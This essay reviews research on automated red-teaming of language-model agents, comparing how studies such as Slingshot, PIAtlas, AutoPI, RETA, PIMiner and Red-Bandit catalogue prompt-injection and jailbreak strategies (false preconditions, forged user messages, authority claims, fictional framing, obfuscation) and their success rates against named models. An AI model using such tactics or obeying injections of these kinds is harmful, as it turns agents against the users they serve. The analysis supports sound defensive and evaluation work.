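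The target, Qwen2.5-32B, is an agent that controls tools for tasks such as banking and email. Slingshot, which started as the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, has no tools of its own and can send up to three messages to persuade the agent to use its tools for a forbidden action. The environment checks whether the agent carried out the action, so that part of the reward doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A judge model adds a score for how coherent the attack is, and the program reduces the total if the target refuses or ends the conversation, or if the attack is gibberish.

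The attacker trained on 70 tasks and was tested on 41 harder ones. On the test tasks, training raised its success rate from 1.7% to 67.0% and reduced the target's refusal rate from 66.8% to 10.0%. Among tasks the attacker solved at all, the average number of attempts needed fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The whole run took about 156 hours of GPU time.

Nellessen and Kachman use the term "imperative overloading" for a strategy in which the attack piles up demands for exact execution in the style of a system prompt. One printed attack with this label consists entirely of commands, while another opens with a question and ends in a string of approving corporate phrases. Nellessen and Kachman give no counts, so it is unclear how many attacks fit the description. It is also unclear whether a second reader would group these two together.

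### What Slingshot's finding says about its target

The attacks are short commands. Their shortness could come from the set-up, since the attacker was instructed to use as few turns as possible, and each message in the three-message version could have at most 64 tokens. To test the effect of these limits, Nellessen and Kachman trained another attacker that sent a single message of up to 1,024 tokens. It still wrote only about 70 tokens, so the 64-token limit doesn't explain the shortness. Its best success rate during training was 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for the three-message version.

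The gibberish penalty partly explains the attacks' brevity. Without it, the attacker often filled all 1,024 tokens by repeating its demands. Nellessen and Kachman argue that the brevity is still not an artefact, because the extra text contained no planning. I think the penalty affected the attacks' length but not their use of commands, since the attacker issued commands with or without it.

Some evidence also suggests that the scoring didn't favour commands. The judge was instructed to assess whether the manipulation was well executed and to penalise attacks that were too obvious. This should have favoured persuasion, but commands scored better. The starting model may still have influenced the result, because a model trained to follow instructions has seen many of them.

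The experiment shows that commands were enough to defeat this target's refusals. It doesn't show that the target would resist drawn-out persuasion, because three messages of 64 tokens leave little room for it, and a single message leaves even less.

Nellessen and Kachman also attacked other targets without further training, and the results limit the conclusion further. The table gives success rates on the same 41 tasks. The first column shows an untrained attacker with a neutral prompt, and the second shows the same attacker prompted to use strategy and stealth.

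| Target | Neutral prompt | Adversarial prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (trained against) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
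| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash is weak evidence of strong transfer, because a neutral prompt reached 40.7% and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Transfer to DeepSeek V3.1 is more convincing. The commands backfired against GPT-5 Nano, which refused 99.0% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 61.6% of those by the untrained attacker with the adversarial prompt.

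Nellessen and Kachman suggest that models share this weakness when their developers used similar safety methods and data. Results within the Qwen2.5 family are evidence against a simple version of that idea. Slingshot was far less successful against the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions than against the 32-billion one, and it was also less successful against them than against DeepSeek's model. Some of what it learned may therefore be specific wording that works well on the 32-billion version.

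### Grouping with embeddings

Nobody can read 100,000 attacks carefully, so researchers often group them by computer. They turn each attack into an embedding and look for clusters of nearby points. But ordinary embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, and the most obvious meaning of an attack is usually its goal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mapped the embeddings of successful attacks and found that strategies formed smaller groups inside clusters that each belonged to one forbidden behaviour.

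Masking the goal helps here too. Another remedy is to embed the bare request and subtract the result from the embedding of the full attack, as *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) does for jailbreaks. The difference should reflect what the attacker added.

Subtracting the request's embedding from the attack's can go wrong when the attack is long. If an embedding behaved like an average over the words, and the request made up a tenth of them, the full attack would be 0.1 × request + 0.9 × wrapper. Subtracting the request would leave 0.9 × wrapper − 0.9 × request, so the topic would still have as much weight as the wrapper, with its sign reversed. Beutel and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing everything along the directions that the goals span.

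As a third remedy, Damianakis and Psounis separated attack templates from their goals and instructed an embedding model to represent how each text is built instead of the request it contains. They then compared the clusters with labels from their own scheme. After correction for chance, agreement was about halfway between random and perfect, and clearly better than without the instruction. The clusters are good enough to help choose which attacks to read, but they put many attacks in the wrong group.

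### Adaptive Instruction Composition

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by giving its attacker a goal and a tactic separately. It draws on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 descriptions of jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. Mixtral-8x7B, an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed, writes the attacks. A tiny network with 2,201 weights learns to choose which request and tactic to give it.

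In each trial, the network scores 500 random pairs, using embeddings of the request and the tactic. Each score combines the predicted success with random variation, which is larger for less familiar pairs, so the system keeps trying new ones. Mixtral turns the highest-scoring pair into an attack, the judge model Llama Guard 2 scores the target's reply, and the network updates. The system can't reuse a pair that has succeeded. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random pairing succeeded 8.8% of the time. A cautious setting that explores widely reached 15.5%, and an aggressive one that exploits what works reached 45.0%.

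Zymet and colleagues then clustered the successful requests and tactics with HDBSCAN, which measures how crowded the area around each point is, joins points from the densest areas outwards, and leaves isolated points unassigned. They required at least 15 points per cluster, used 15 neighbours to measure density, and stopped splitting clusters below a distance of 0.25.

For the cautious setting, this produced 14 topic clusters and nine families of tactics. The largest topics were mental health (23.6% of the total), fraud and cybercrime (18.0%) and medical misinformation (14.5%). The largest tactic families were fictional framing (30.8%), role-playing (26.7%) and obfuscation (22.3%).

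These shares don't rank the target's weaknesses, because they also depend on how common each family is among the 13,311 available tactics. If fictional framing makes up 30% of those tactics, a 30.8% share of successes means it works about as well as the average tactic. The available tactics serve as the reference policy here, so the useful figure is each family's share of the successes divided by its share of the available tactics.

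The clusters group the ingredients given to Mixtral, so they don't describe the finished attacks either. In two of the three attacks that Zymet and colleagues print in full, Mixtral also dictates how the reply must begin, which neither tactic description mentions. That addition may have helped the attacks succeed, but clustering the ingredients can't reveal it.

In the aggressive setting, the attacker concentrated on fewer topics but still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes against another target, Mistral-7B. Zymet and colleagues infer that their targets have defences against certain topics but not necessarily against certain tactics. But this count treats each differently worded description as a separate tactic, so most of the 480 could belong to one family. Comparing how the shares of the nine families changed would test the inference better.

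It is also unclear how much the clusters reflect weaknesses specific to Llama-3-70B. An aggressive chooser trained against that model succeeded against Mistral-7B 55.5% of the time, nearly as often as one trained against Mistral-7B itself (56.7%). The two models may share weaknesses, or Llama Guard 2, which judged both models' replies, may flag replies on certain topics too readily.

### Why the number of clusters means little

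The aggressive setting gave 24 topic clusters instead of 14. Zymet and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of successes, about 4,500 compared with 1,552. Each cluster needed at least 15 points, which is 1% of the smaller set but only 0.3% of the larger one, so the larger set could be divided into much finer groups. The larger set also contained fewer different requests (1,052, compared with 1,321), so many of its points were repeats. If the clustering counted repeats, a few frequently repeated requests could have formed dense clusters of their own. The ten extra clusters are therefore not evidence of ten extra weaknesses.

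K-means, another common method, makes the dependence on settings more obvious because the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a collection of 208,095 different prompts from a prompt-injection contest, uses it to form 500 clusters, the largest of which hold 1,000 to 3,000 prompts. The paper concludes that even the most common strategies make up only a small part of the data, but 500 clusters average only 416 prompts each, so small clusters were almost guaranteed. The collection also comes with a much coarser set of three labels: direct instruction, obfuscation and social engineering.

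Researchers can check how much a grouping depends on such choices by rerunning it with, say, half and double the minimum cluster size, and with repeated attacks removed. Two readers can then label masked attacks from each group that still appears. If they can't agree on what the attacks in a group have in common, the group probably reflects the embedding more than anything the attacker learned.

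## Extracting strategies automatically

A language model can label every attack from a training run, whereas people can carefully label only a few hundred. The model can sort the attacks into predefined categories, which makes attackers easy to compare, or derive categories from the attacks themselves, which allows for strategies nobody had listed.

### A fixed catalogue

Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by the part of the text they rely on, and PIAtlas is the full catalogue behind this scheme. They derived the classes from a simplified account of six decisions a model makes when it finds an instruction in its context. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses the form of its reply. An attacker can influence each decision by changing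 one part of the text while keeping the request the same, which gives six classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | Cancelling earlier instructions, adding a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | Fake role tags, counterfeit tool results |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 8 | Encoding, switching language |
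| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | Claims of authority, urgency or obligation |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | Personas, fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | Forbidding refusal, dictating the opening words |

The 34 techniques divide further into 131 sub-techniques. Short rules settle the common borderline cases. A claim of authority is social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose and structural spoofing if it appears in a fake system tag. Arguing the target out of refusing is social engineering, while simply forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. An attack gets every label that fits. The median attack among the templates that Damianakis and Psounis collected from thirteen benchmarks combines two classes and three techniques.

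The false precondition from the bicycle page is not one of the 34 techniques. PIAtlas would probably label it as both a step added to the user's task and a pretext, and also as a counterfeit tool result if it is written as an error message. An analyst counting false preconditions therefore has to look for a combination of labels, and the legal notice and the error message will share only some of them.

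Each class has a test that an annotator can apply to the text alone. This makes labelling consistent, but the label "social engineering" then means only that the attack gives the target a reason to comply, whether or not that reason had any effect.

To check that six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one class, judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and found none that needed a seventh class. But the labelling itself could never reveal a missing class, because every injection contains an instruction, and an attack that passes no other test still counts as instruction manipulation. If a trained attacker discovered a mechanism outside the six classes, the labels might show only a plain command that works surprisingly often.

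### How accurate the labels are

For PIAtlas, a language model labelled 8,663 attack templates and quoted the words that justified each label. The first author then labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers. Damianakis and Psounis compare the two sets of labels with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model found). The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

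The figure for classes overstates the model's ability, because 99.2% of the benchmark templates use instruction manipulation. A labeller that gave every one of those templates only this label would still score about 0.68. The human reference labels also came from someone who had helped write the definitions. The comparison therefore shows that a model can apply the definitions as their designer does, but independent readers might disagree more.

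Small labelling errors matter most for rare strategies. Suppose training raises an attacker's use of false preconditions from 1% to 60% of its attacks, a factor of 60. A labeller that correctly labels 90% of the attacks that use false preconditions, but also applies the label to 2% of other attacks, would show a rise from 2.9% to 55%, a factor of only 19. Most of the error in that factor comes from the starting model's attacks, so researchers comparing the two models should check those labels by hand.

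Labels can also describe only the attacks in the sample. In the LLMail-Inject contest, where people attacked a defended email assistant, 69% of a sample of 4,000 templates used obfuscation and 76% used structural spoofing, compared with 5% and 35% of the benchmark templates. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour these classes. But only about 2% of the distinct submissions from this contest and a similar one succeeded, so the figures are better evidence of what people tried than of what worked.

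### Using the catalogue to compare attackers

AutoPI, which the same two researchers published in November 2026, uses the catalogue both to attack and to measure other attackers. It needs no training. For each scenario, it first tries one standard template. A fixed model, Qwen3.6-35B, then writes one injection for every sub-technique and three new variants of each one that failed, guided by a judge's diagnosis of the failure. (AutoPI uses 132 sub-techniques, because the published list had none for one technique.) This makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. In a second mode, AutoPI only rewrites the standard template, up to 600 times.

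Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The first was the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, trained by reinforcement learning against three OpenAI models. The second was the search method from *AutoDojo*, which is also untrained. The third, PIMiner, comes from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and is designed to write down its own strategies. PIMiner's weights never change, but it had built its library of strategies against this same target.

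The labelling covered the first successful attack in each scenario that an attacker broke, across all the targets and benchmarks in the study. That came to 3,171 broken scenarios and 2,485 different texts. The procedure went as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 received one text, without the name of the attacker, the scenario or the technique that the attacker had been asked to use.
2. It listed every sub-technique it found and quoted the words that showed it.
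3. Two more calls to the same model did this independently.
4. A label counted if at least two of the three calls gave it.

The annotators' agreement averaged 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, where agreement is the number of labels two calls shared divided by the number of labels either gave. Three calls to one model have the same biases and blind spots, so these figures show that the labels are repeatable but are weaker evidence that the labels are correct.

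To measure accuracy, Damianakis and Psounis ran trial calls on 64 texts, and one of the two researchers decided the 120 labels on which the calls disagreed. Against these reference labels, a single call had an F1 of 0.95 for classes and 0.89 for techniques. For sub-techniques, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.87. Because the researcher reviewed only disagreements, a mistake that every call made would apparently have counted as correct, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

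Claude's provider also blocked 5.2% of the calls as unsafe. As a result, Damianakis and Psounis left out 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke on AgentDojo and 5% of those that the *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke. If the filter blocks some strategies more often than others, the labels undercount those strategies.

A further check compared the annotators' labels with the technique each attack was meant to use. In successful attacks from AutoPI's generator, the annotators found the intended technique 78% of the time. In the other cases, the generator may not have followed its instructions, or the annotators may have missed the technique. Either way, the intended technique is a poor substitute for a label based on the finished text.

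### What the labels show about a trained attacker

The table gives the main results. The success rates cover the three groups of tasks that all the attackers support, and each attacker used roughly the same amount of compute, including any training. The exception is AutoDojo, which used about three times as much, so its success rate is an upper limit. The other columns come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques with a success, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes, on average |
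|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 96.9% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | 73.6% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, one template rewritten | 86.9% | 20 | 14.9 |

The *Climbing the Hill* attacker used 21 techniques but relied on very few. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, and about as many presented the attacker's goal as a step of the user's task. In 95%, the attacker argued that the target had an obligation. PIMiner was less uniform. Its three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. In AutoPI's full sweep, no technique appeared in more than 72% of successes.

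There are three problems with concluding from the 99% figure that Qwen3.6-35B is weak to authority. The attacker never trained against Qwen, so it learned its habits on other targets. Its prompt also includes an instruction to sound authoritative, which could account for much of the 99%. And the annotators labelled only successful attacks, so the labels can't show whether failed attacks claim authority just as often.

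The length of the attacks also makes it harder to tell which techniques matter. The trained attacker's successful injections have a median length of 219 words, compared with 31 for those from AutoPI's sweep. A long text can include many techniques that contribute nothing. The trained attacker's successes have five to six sub-technique labels on average, while those from the sweep have about two. AutoPI's short attacks broke fewer scenarios, so some of the extra text may be useful, but the labels alone aren't enough to tell which part.

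The labels give stronger evidence about what a trained attacker misses. AutoPI broke the target by using fictional framing and by writing the whole instruction in another language. None of the other three attackers succeeded with either technique, so the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's nearly 800 successes show no sign of these two weaknesses.

Narrow attacks can come from search as well as from reinforcement learning. When AutoPI only rewrote one template, 99% of its successes kept a technique from that template, and its samples contained fewer techniques than samples of the same size from the trained attacker. A search that starts from a single point and stops at the first success will tend to stay near that point.

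### The equal-sample and circularity checks

An attacker with 800 successes has more chances to show a rare technique than one with 100. To correct for this, Damianakis and Psounis drew random sets of 98 successes from each attacker and counted the techniques in each set. The standard template alone broke 98 scenarios, the fewest of any attacker. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from 31 techniques against 22 to 22.9 against 20.4. The lead was wider, at 26.0 against 20.8, when the sets had 132 successes each and included only scenarios that the standard template couldn't break.

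Even in samples of the same size, attackers that combine many techniques in one text get higher technique counts. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, samples of eight successful attacks contained 16.9 techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for the *Climbing the Hill* attacker and 8.8 for AutoPI. AutoPI's attacks there differed more from one another, but each was labelled with fewer techniques.

A more serious concern is that AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas and its coverage is also measured against PIAtlas, so a high score could simply reflect how the attacks were made. Hiding the intended technique from the annotators only partly solves this. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured variety without PIAtlas. They masked each attack's goal, embedded the rest, and calculated the average distance between attacks and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct attacks.

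With the main embedding model, AutoPI's sweep had an average distance of 0.47 and a Vendi score of 9.7. PIMiner was almost as varied (0.45 and 9.7), while the *Climbing the Hill* attacker was less varied (0.32 and 5.9). But this embedding model is not fully independent of the catalogue, because the PIAtlas study recommended it for having the clusters that best matched the PIAtlas labels, and it was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy. With a second embedding model and no such instruction, PIMiner was the most varied, and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker was about as varied as AutoPI.

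On the scenarios that the standard template couldn't break, AutoPI led on both measures with both models. This is good evidence that it finds more variety on harder scenarios. The claim that the trained attacker is narrower across all scenarios depends more on accepting the catalogue's criteria for what counts as different.

### Learning a dictionary of skills

Clustering is the simplest way to derive categories from attacks, but it puts each attack in only one group, and the groups tend to reflect wording. When Damianakis and Psounis clustered their benchmark templates, each benchmark's writing style affected the grouping more than shared technique did. Pairs from different benchmarks with identical technique labels landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

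Dictionary learning deals with both problems because it works on descriptions of the attacks and lets one attack combine several skills. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) used it on jailbreaks, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to prompt injection in a system called RETA. The second paper adopts the first paper's finding that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. If that is generally true, a short list of skills should be enough to describe many attacks.

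RETA builds its dictionary like this:

1. A language model reads an attack and writes a strategy record, which is a short name and an explanation of how the attack makes the injected task seem like something the target should do.
2. An embedding model turns the explanation into a vector, *x*, scaled to length 1.
3. An algorithm looks for a limited set of vectors, called primitives, from which it can rebuild every record using only a few primitives at a time.
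4. For each primitive, the program finds the five records most closely tied to it, and a language model summarises them as a named skill.

The third step is a trade-off. If *V* holds the primitives and *a* the weights used to rebuild one record, the algorithm minimises the sum over all records of

½ · ‖*x* − *Va*‖² + α · (|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …)

The first term measures how badly the combination matches the record. The second penalizes the weights, so an extra primitive is used only if it improves the match by more than the penalty it adds, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The primitives can't be longer than 1, because long primitives with tiny weights would otherwise give the same match with almost no penalty. The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current primitives and improving the primitives for the current weights.

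In an invented two-dimensional example, one primitive, (1, 0), stands for a false precondition, the other, (0, 1), stands for a claim of authority, and α is 0.1. An attack with the record (0.8, 0.6) gets weights of 0.7 and 0.5, so it combines both skills. An attack with the record (0.997, 0.08) gets weights of about 0.9 and 0, because its authority component, 0.08, is smaller than α. A clustering method would have to put the first attack in one group or the other.

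The skills RETA learned include pretending that the user's task is already finished before giving new instructions, and disguising the attacker's task as an entry in the agent's own to-do list. Neither came from a predefined list, but both would fit within existing PIAtlas classes, so categories learned from attacks can still end up close to the fixed ones.

### Rewarding what the dictionary can't explain

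He and colleagues use the dictionary to train an attacker. The dictionary might help because, in their pilot experiment, the attacks they generated with RL-Hammer to train a defence clustered around two well-known templates.

For each new attack, the system writes a strategy record and finds the primitives that best rebuild it. A judge model then reads the descriptions of those skills and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The novelty reward is

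1 − (rating − 1)/4

so an attack that the known skills explain completely earns 0, and one that they don't explain at all earns 1. The attacker receives a separate reward, with more weight, if the attack works.

The rolling dictionary changes during training. It starts with skills from older attack templates that had worked on the target. Every 50 training steps, the system adds records of successful attacks rated 1 or 2 and relearns the dictionary. A strategy that was new in one period therefore receives little reward for novelty in the next.

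Only successful attacks enter the dictionary, but the novelty reward doesn't depend on success. In principle, an attacker could keep earning it by failing in the same unusual way, because the failed strategy would still count as new each time. Success is weighted more heavily than novelty, which should discourage this but doesn't rule it out.

To measure the effect of the novelty reward, He and colleagues trained attackers with and without it and scored both against a separate, fixed dictionary. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means the attacks are harder to explain with known skills. The score rose from 0.797 to 0.860 over five periods of training without the reward, which fits the narrowing seen in other attackers, but fell from 0.777 to 0.659 with it.

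This is encouraging, but the attacker was rewarded for lowering the same kind of score. RL-Hammer's attackers earned a variety bonus by opening with irrelevant questions, and an attacker trained with a dictionary might similarly learn to write attacks that the describing model describes in unusual ways. Better evidence, from outside the scoring system, is that training a defence on the more novel attacks also made it more resistant to a family of attacks it had not seen.

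The dictionary is also limited as evidence about the target because it captures patterns in a language model's descriptions of the attacks. If that model mentions urgency in every record, urgency will probably become a skill, whether or not it affects the target. As with clusters, the number of skills depends on the settings, here the number of primitives and α, so it is not a count of the target's weaknesses.

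### Libraries that language models write

PIMiner has a language model describe each strategy in prose instead of using embeddings. Each entry in its library includes a general recipe, the targets and tasks on which the strategy has worked, examples with an explanation of why each succeeded, and the conditions under which the strategy is expected to fail.

Wang and colleagues built the main library from 20 AgentDojo scenarios and 20 from IPI Arena, running each set against four targets in turn: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the instances on the attacking side were Claude Opus 4.7. For each scenario, one instance chose up to three promising strategies from the library. A second made up to ten attempts, explaining before each new one why the last had failed. At the end of a run, a third instance, called the digester, read all the successes together and sorted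 them by "core mechanism" rather than wording. It could add an attack to an existing strategy, widen that strategy's description, or create a new entry. It also used the failures to narrow entries that were too broad.

This produced seven strategies. The most common, with 50 recorded examples, is the false precondition seen earlier, which presents the attacker's action as a required step before the agent can continue. The second, with 29, forges a new message from the user. These two account for about 80% of the examples, and none of the other five has more than eight.

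PIMiner, which uses a library of written strategies, and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker, which was trained by reinforcement learning, both ended up using false preconditions. The two results are not entirely independent, because both attackers practised on GPT-5-nano.

Wang and colleagues take the distribution of examples to reflect how effective each strategy is against each target, but the examples are only successes, recorded without the number of attempts. For instance, 18 of the 29 examples of forged messages worked on GPT-5-nano, and all eight examples of imitating someone the target already trusts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strategy that enters the library early can be tried in every later run, so it gets more attempts and collects more examples. The digester is also instructed to prefer existing entries to new ones. A library can therefore narrow to a few strategies, much as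 a trained attacker does, even though no weights change.

The number seven also depends on the digester's judgment. Three of the strategies involve forging a statement from the user or another trusted party, and another reader might merge them. In the AutoPI comparison, a library built by the same method produced attacks that covered 22 PIAtlas techniques. The two schemes divide attacks at different levels of detail.

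### Learning from failed attacks

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives strategies from failed attacks instead. The targets are agents that operate a computer, and the attack is placed in a forum comment that the agent reads. After a failed attempt, a language model diagnoses what stopped the attack and proposes a principle for getting past it. This principle is added to a shared library, which starts with eleven principles written by hand.

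The new principles raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 54% against Claude Opus 4.6, from 10% to 24% against Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, over 50 cases with up to ten attempts each. A program determined success by checking the state of the computer, so no model judge could inflate these figures.

Xiong and colleagues also tried two principles learned from Opus 4.6 on the other targets. One, which relies on something in the environment that seems to confirm the attacker's claim, raised success against Gemini from 8% (four cases) to 18% (nine). The other raised it only to 12% (six). They suggest that the first principle exploits a defence that doesn't depend on the model's architecture, but five more successes are weak evidence for that.

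*SIR* calls its principles candidates and acknowledges that some failures don't come from a defence. An agent may have missed the comment or made an unrelated mistake. The analyser still writes a principle for each failure, so some of its diagnoses will describe defences that don't exist.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. The system starts with 16 skills taken from earlier work. It groups the requests for which every skill failed, asks a model what the failures have in common, and then refines a skill, combines several or creates a new one. This raised the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 13.4 on another. One of the new skills disguises a request as an unfinished document for the target to complete. The original 16 already included code completion and table filling, so whether this is a new strategy depends on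 how broadly one defines the old ones.

A new skill stays in the library if it solves at least one request that earlier attempts had not, which is easy to do by chance. Suppose 50 requests remain, and any new attempt has a 1% chance of success on each. A skill that adds nothing would still have about a 40% chance of being kept, and its description would then be taken as an explanation of why it worked.

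### Tested or only asserted

These experiments show that the libraries are useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library to PAIR, an older method that revises an attack after each failure, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%, so the library also helps an attacker other than the one it came from.

The explanations may not be what helps. Each entry also includes a recipe and several examples, and a capable model can imitate a working example without an explanation of why it works. Wang and colleagues removed the entire library in another test, but that can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recipes and examples. A better test would keep the recipes and examples but delete the explanations or swap them between strategies. If the attacks succeeded just as often, the explanations would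 not be what helped. For *SIR*, a comparable control would add plausible principles unrelated to the failures, since any new suggestion might make the attacks more varied.

PIMiner's record of earlier attempts often contains a failure followed by a success, but this is weak evidence for its explanations. The attacker usually rewrites the whole text between attempts, so many things change at once. An attack can also succeed by chance, and a model asked to explain that success would probably still give a reason. If an attack works 20% of the time and is repeated unchanged, it has about an 18% chance of failing three times and then succeeding on the fourth or fifth attempt.

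PIMiner's explanations can be tested because each entry includes a prediction of where its strategy should fail. However, the digester revises these predictions after seeing the results, so a good fit to past runs is weak evidence for them. A researcher could instead freeze the library, prepare 100 new attacks, and have two models predict which will succeed. One model would read only the examples, while the other would also read the explanations. If the second model did no better, the explanations would have added nothing to the examples.

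PIAtlas avoids much of this problem by claiming less. Its annotators must point to words in the text, so a reader can check whether they are there. The risk is that someone later treats the label as the cause of the attack's success.

### Compared with reading by hand

| | Reading by hand | Fixed catalogue | Dictionary learning | Written library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, practical for a few hundred attacks | Three model calls per text in AutoPI | Several model calls per attack, plus relearning the dictionary | Many model calls, plus new attacks on the target |
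| Repeatability | Depends on the readers, and can be measured | High, about 0.90 agreement on techniques | Depends on the describing model and the settings | Depends on the model and the order of targets |
| Novelty | Good, if readers look beyond their expectations | Poor, since every attack fits some class | Good at flagging unfamiliar attacks | Possible, but the model decides what is new |
| Risk of invented explanations | Moderate | Low for the labels, higher for conclusions drawn from them | Moderate, because a model writes the descriptions | High, because each entry must explain its successes |

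The methods work best in combination. A catalogue is the easiest way to count techniques at each stage of training. It also makes it practical to label the starting model's attacks and the failed attacks, which would supply two comparisons missing from the AutoPI results for the trained attacker. A dictionary can then pick out the attacks that known skills explain worst, so that people read the ones most likely to contain something new. They should also read some attacks that the catalogue labelled as plain commands but that work unusually often, since a mechanism without its own class would get that label.

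## Looking inside the attacker

Labels, dictionaries and written libraries all start from the text an attacker produces. Someone with access to the attacker's weights can also look for strategies it could use but rarely does, and for an internal prediction, formed before the attack, of what will work against this target.

Such a search cannot find any information about the target that is missing from a complete training log. The target influences the attacker's weights only through the outcomes of the attacks it receives (and, for GPT-Red, through the replies that the testing tool returns), so one could in principle recompute the final weights from the starting model, the random seeds and the log. For strategies the attacker never tried, the internals can offer only extrapolation. They may still be useful as a summary, because a few early successes with a rare strategy are easy to overlook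 among 99,000 attacks, and sometimes nobody has kept the log. The log ratio already ranks strategies that a researcher can name, so the main hope is that the internals will reveal some that nobody has thought of.

### Attackers with labelled strategies

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) built a jailbreak attacker that chooses among labelled strategies, so its choices need no interpretation. They trained ten LoRA experts, which are small add-ons to the weights of the language model Mistral-7B. Each expert writes in one style, such as role play, slang, claims of authority or historical scenarios. The safety classifier Llama Guard provided the reward by judging whether the expert's prompt was itself unsafe. This training didn't involve a target model, so the experts contain no information about any target's weaknesses.

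The target comes in only when the attack begins. For each attempt, a program picks a style, the matching expert writes a prompt, the target replies, and a smaller version of Llama Guard scores the reply. The program then uses the scores so far to pick the next style. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Ziakas and colleagues tried two rules for solving it. The ε-greedy rule takes the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The UCB rule takes the style with the highest value of

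average reward + √(2 · ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of attempts so far and *n* the number with that style, so styles with few attempts get a bonus.

The attacker made ten attempts at each request in the test set, which was a fifth of AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. Under UCB, at least one attempt worked for 93.3% of requests to GPT-4o and 98.1% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so the real success rates are probably lower. The table shows which styles each rule used most.

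| Target | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hypotheticals 17.2%, authority 16.9% | Hypotheticals 75.7%, slang 10.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Historical scenarios 34.7%, role play 14.0% | Uncommon dialects 71.3%, hypotheticals 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Historical scenarios 22.7%, word play 11.2% | Uncommon dialects 45.6%, historical scenarios 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios 23.7%, role play and word play 10.2% each | Slang 45.8%, historical scenarios 24.3% |

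Ziakas and colleagues treat these shares as evidence of each target's weaknesses, but the two rules agree on the top style only for Llama-3.1-8B. They describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as vulnerable to dialects and hypotheticals, which matches the ε-greedy column, and GPT-4o as most affected by historical scenarios and role play, which matches the UCB column.

The ε-greedy shares exaggerate small differences, because the rule gives nine attempts in ten to whichever style is ahead, however narrowly. A style that never takes the lead gets about 1% of the attempts, or roughly ten out of 1,040. The UCB shares are more informative, because that rule tends to keep the quantity above about equal for all styles, so a reader can estimate the rewards from the shares. If the program ran through all 1,040 attempts without restarting, historical scenarios had about 247 attempts against GPT-4o and a final bonus of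 0.24. A style with a 7.3% share had about 76 attempts and a bonus of 0.43, so historical scenarios must have succeeded roughly 19 percentage points more often. Trying every style equally often and publishing the success rates would give a better profile than either column.

Such a profile also depends on the experts. A style may do badly because its expert writes it badly, or do well because the request has changed. For a request about software that makes cars crash, the printed historical example asks only how to help an inventor control objects from a distance. A target could answer that harmlessly, and the check for refusal phrases would count a success. (Llama Guard, which guides the choice of style, might not.)

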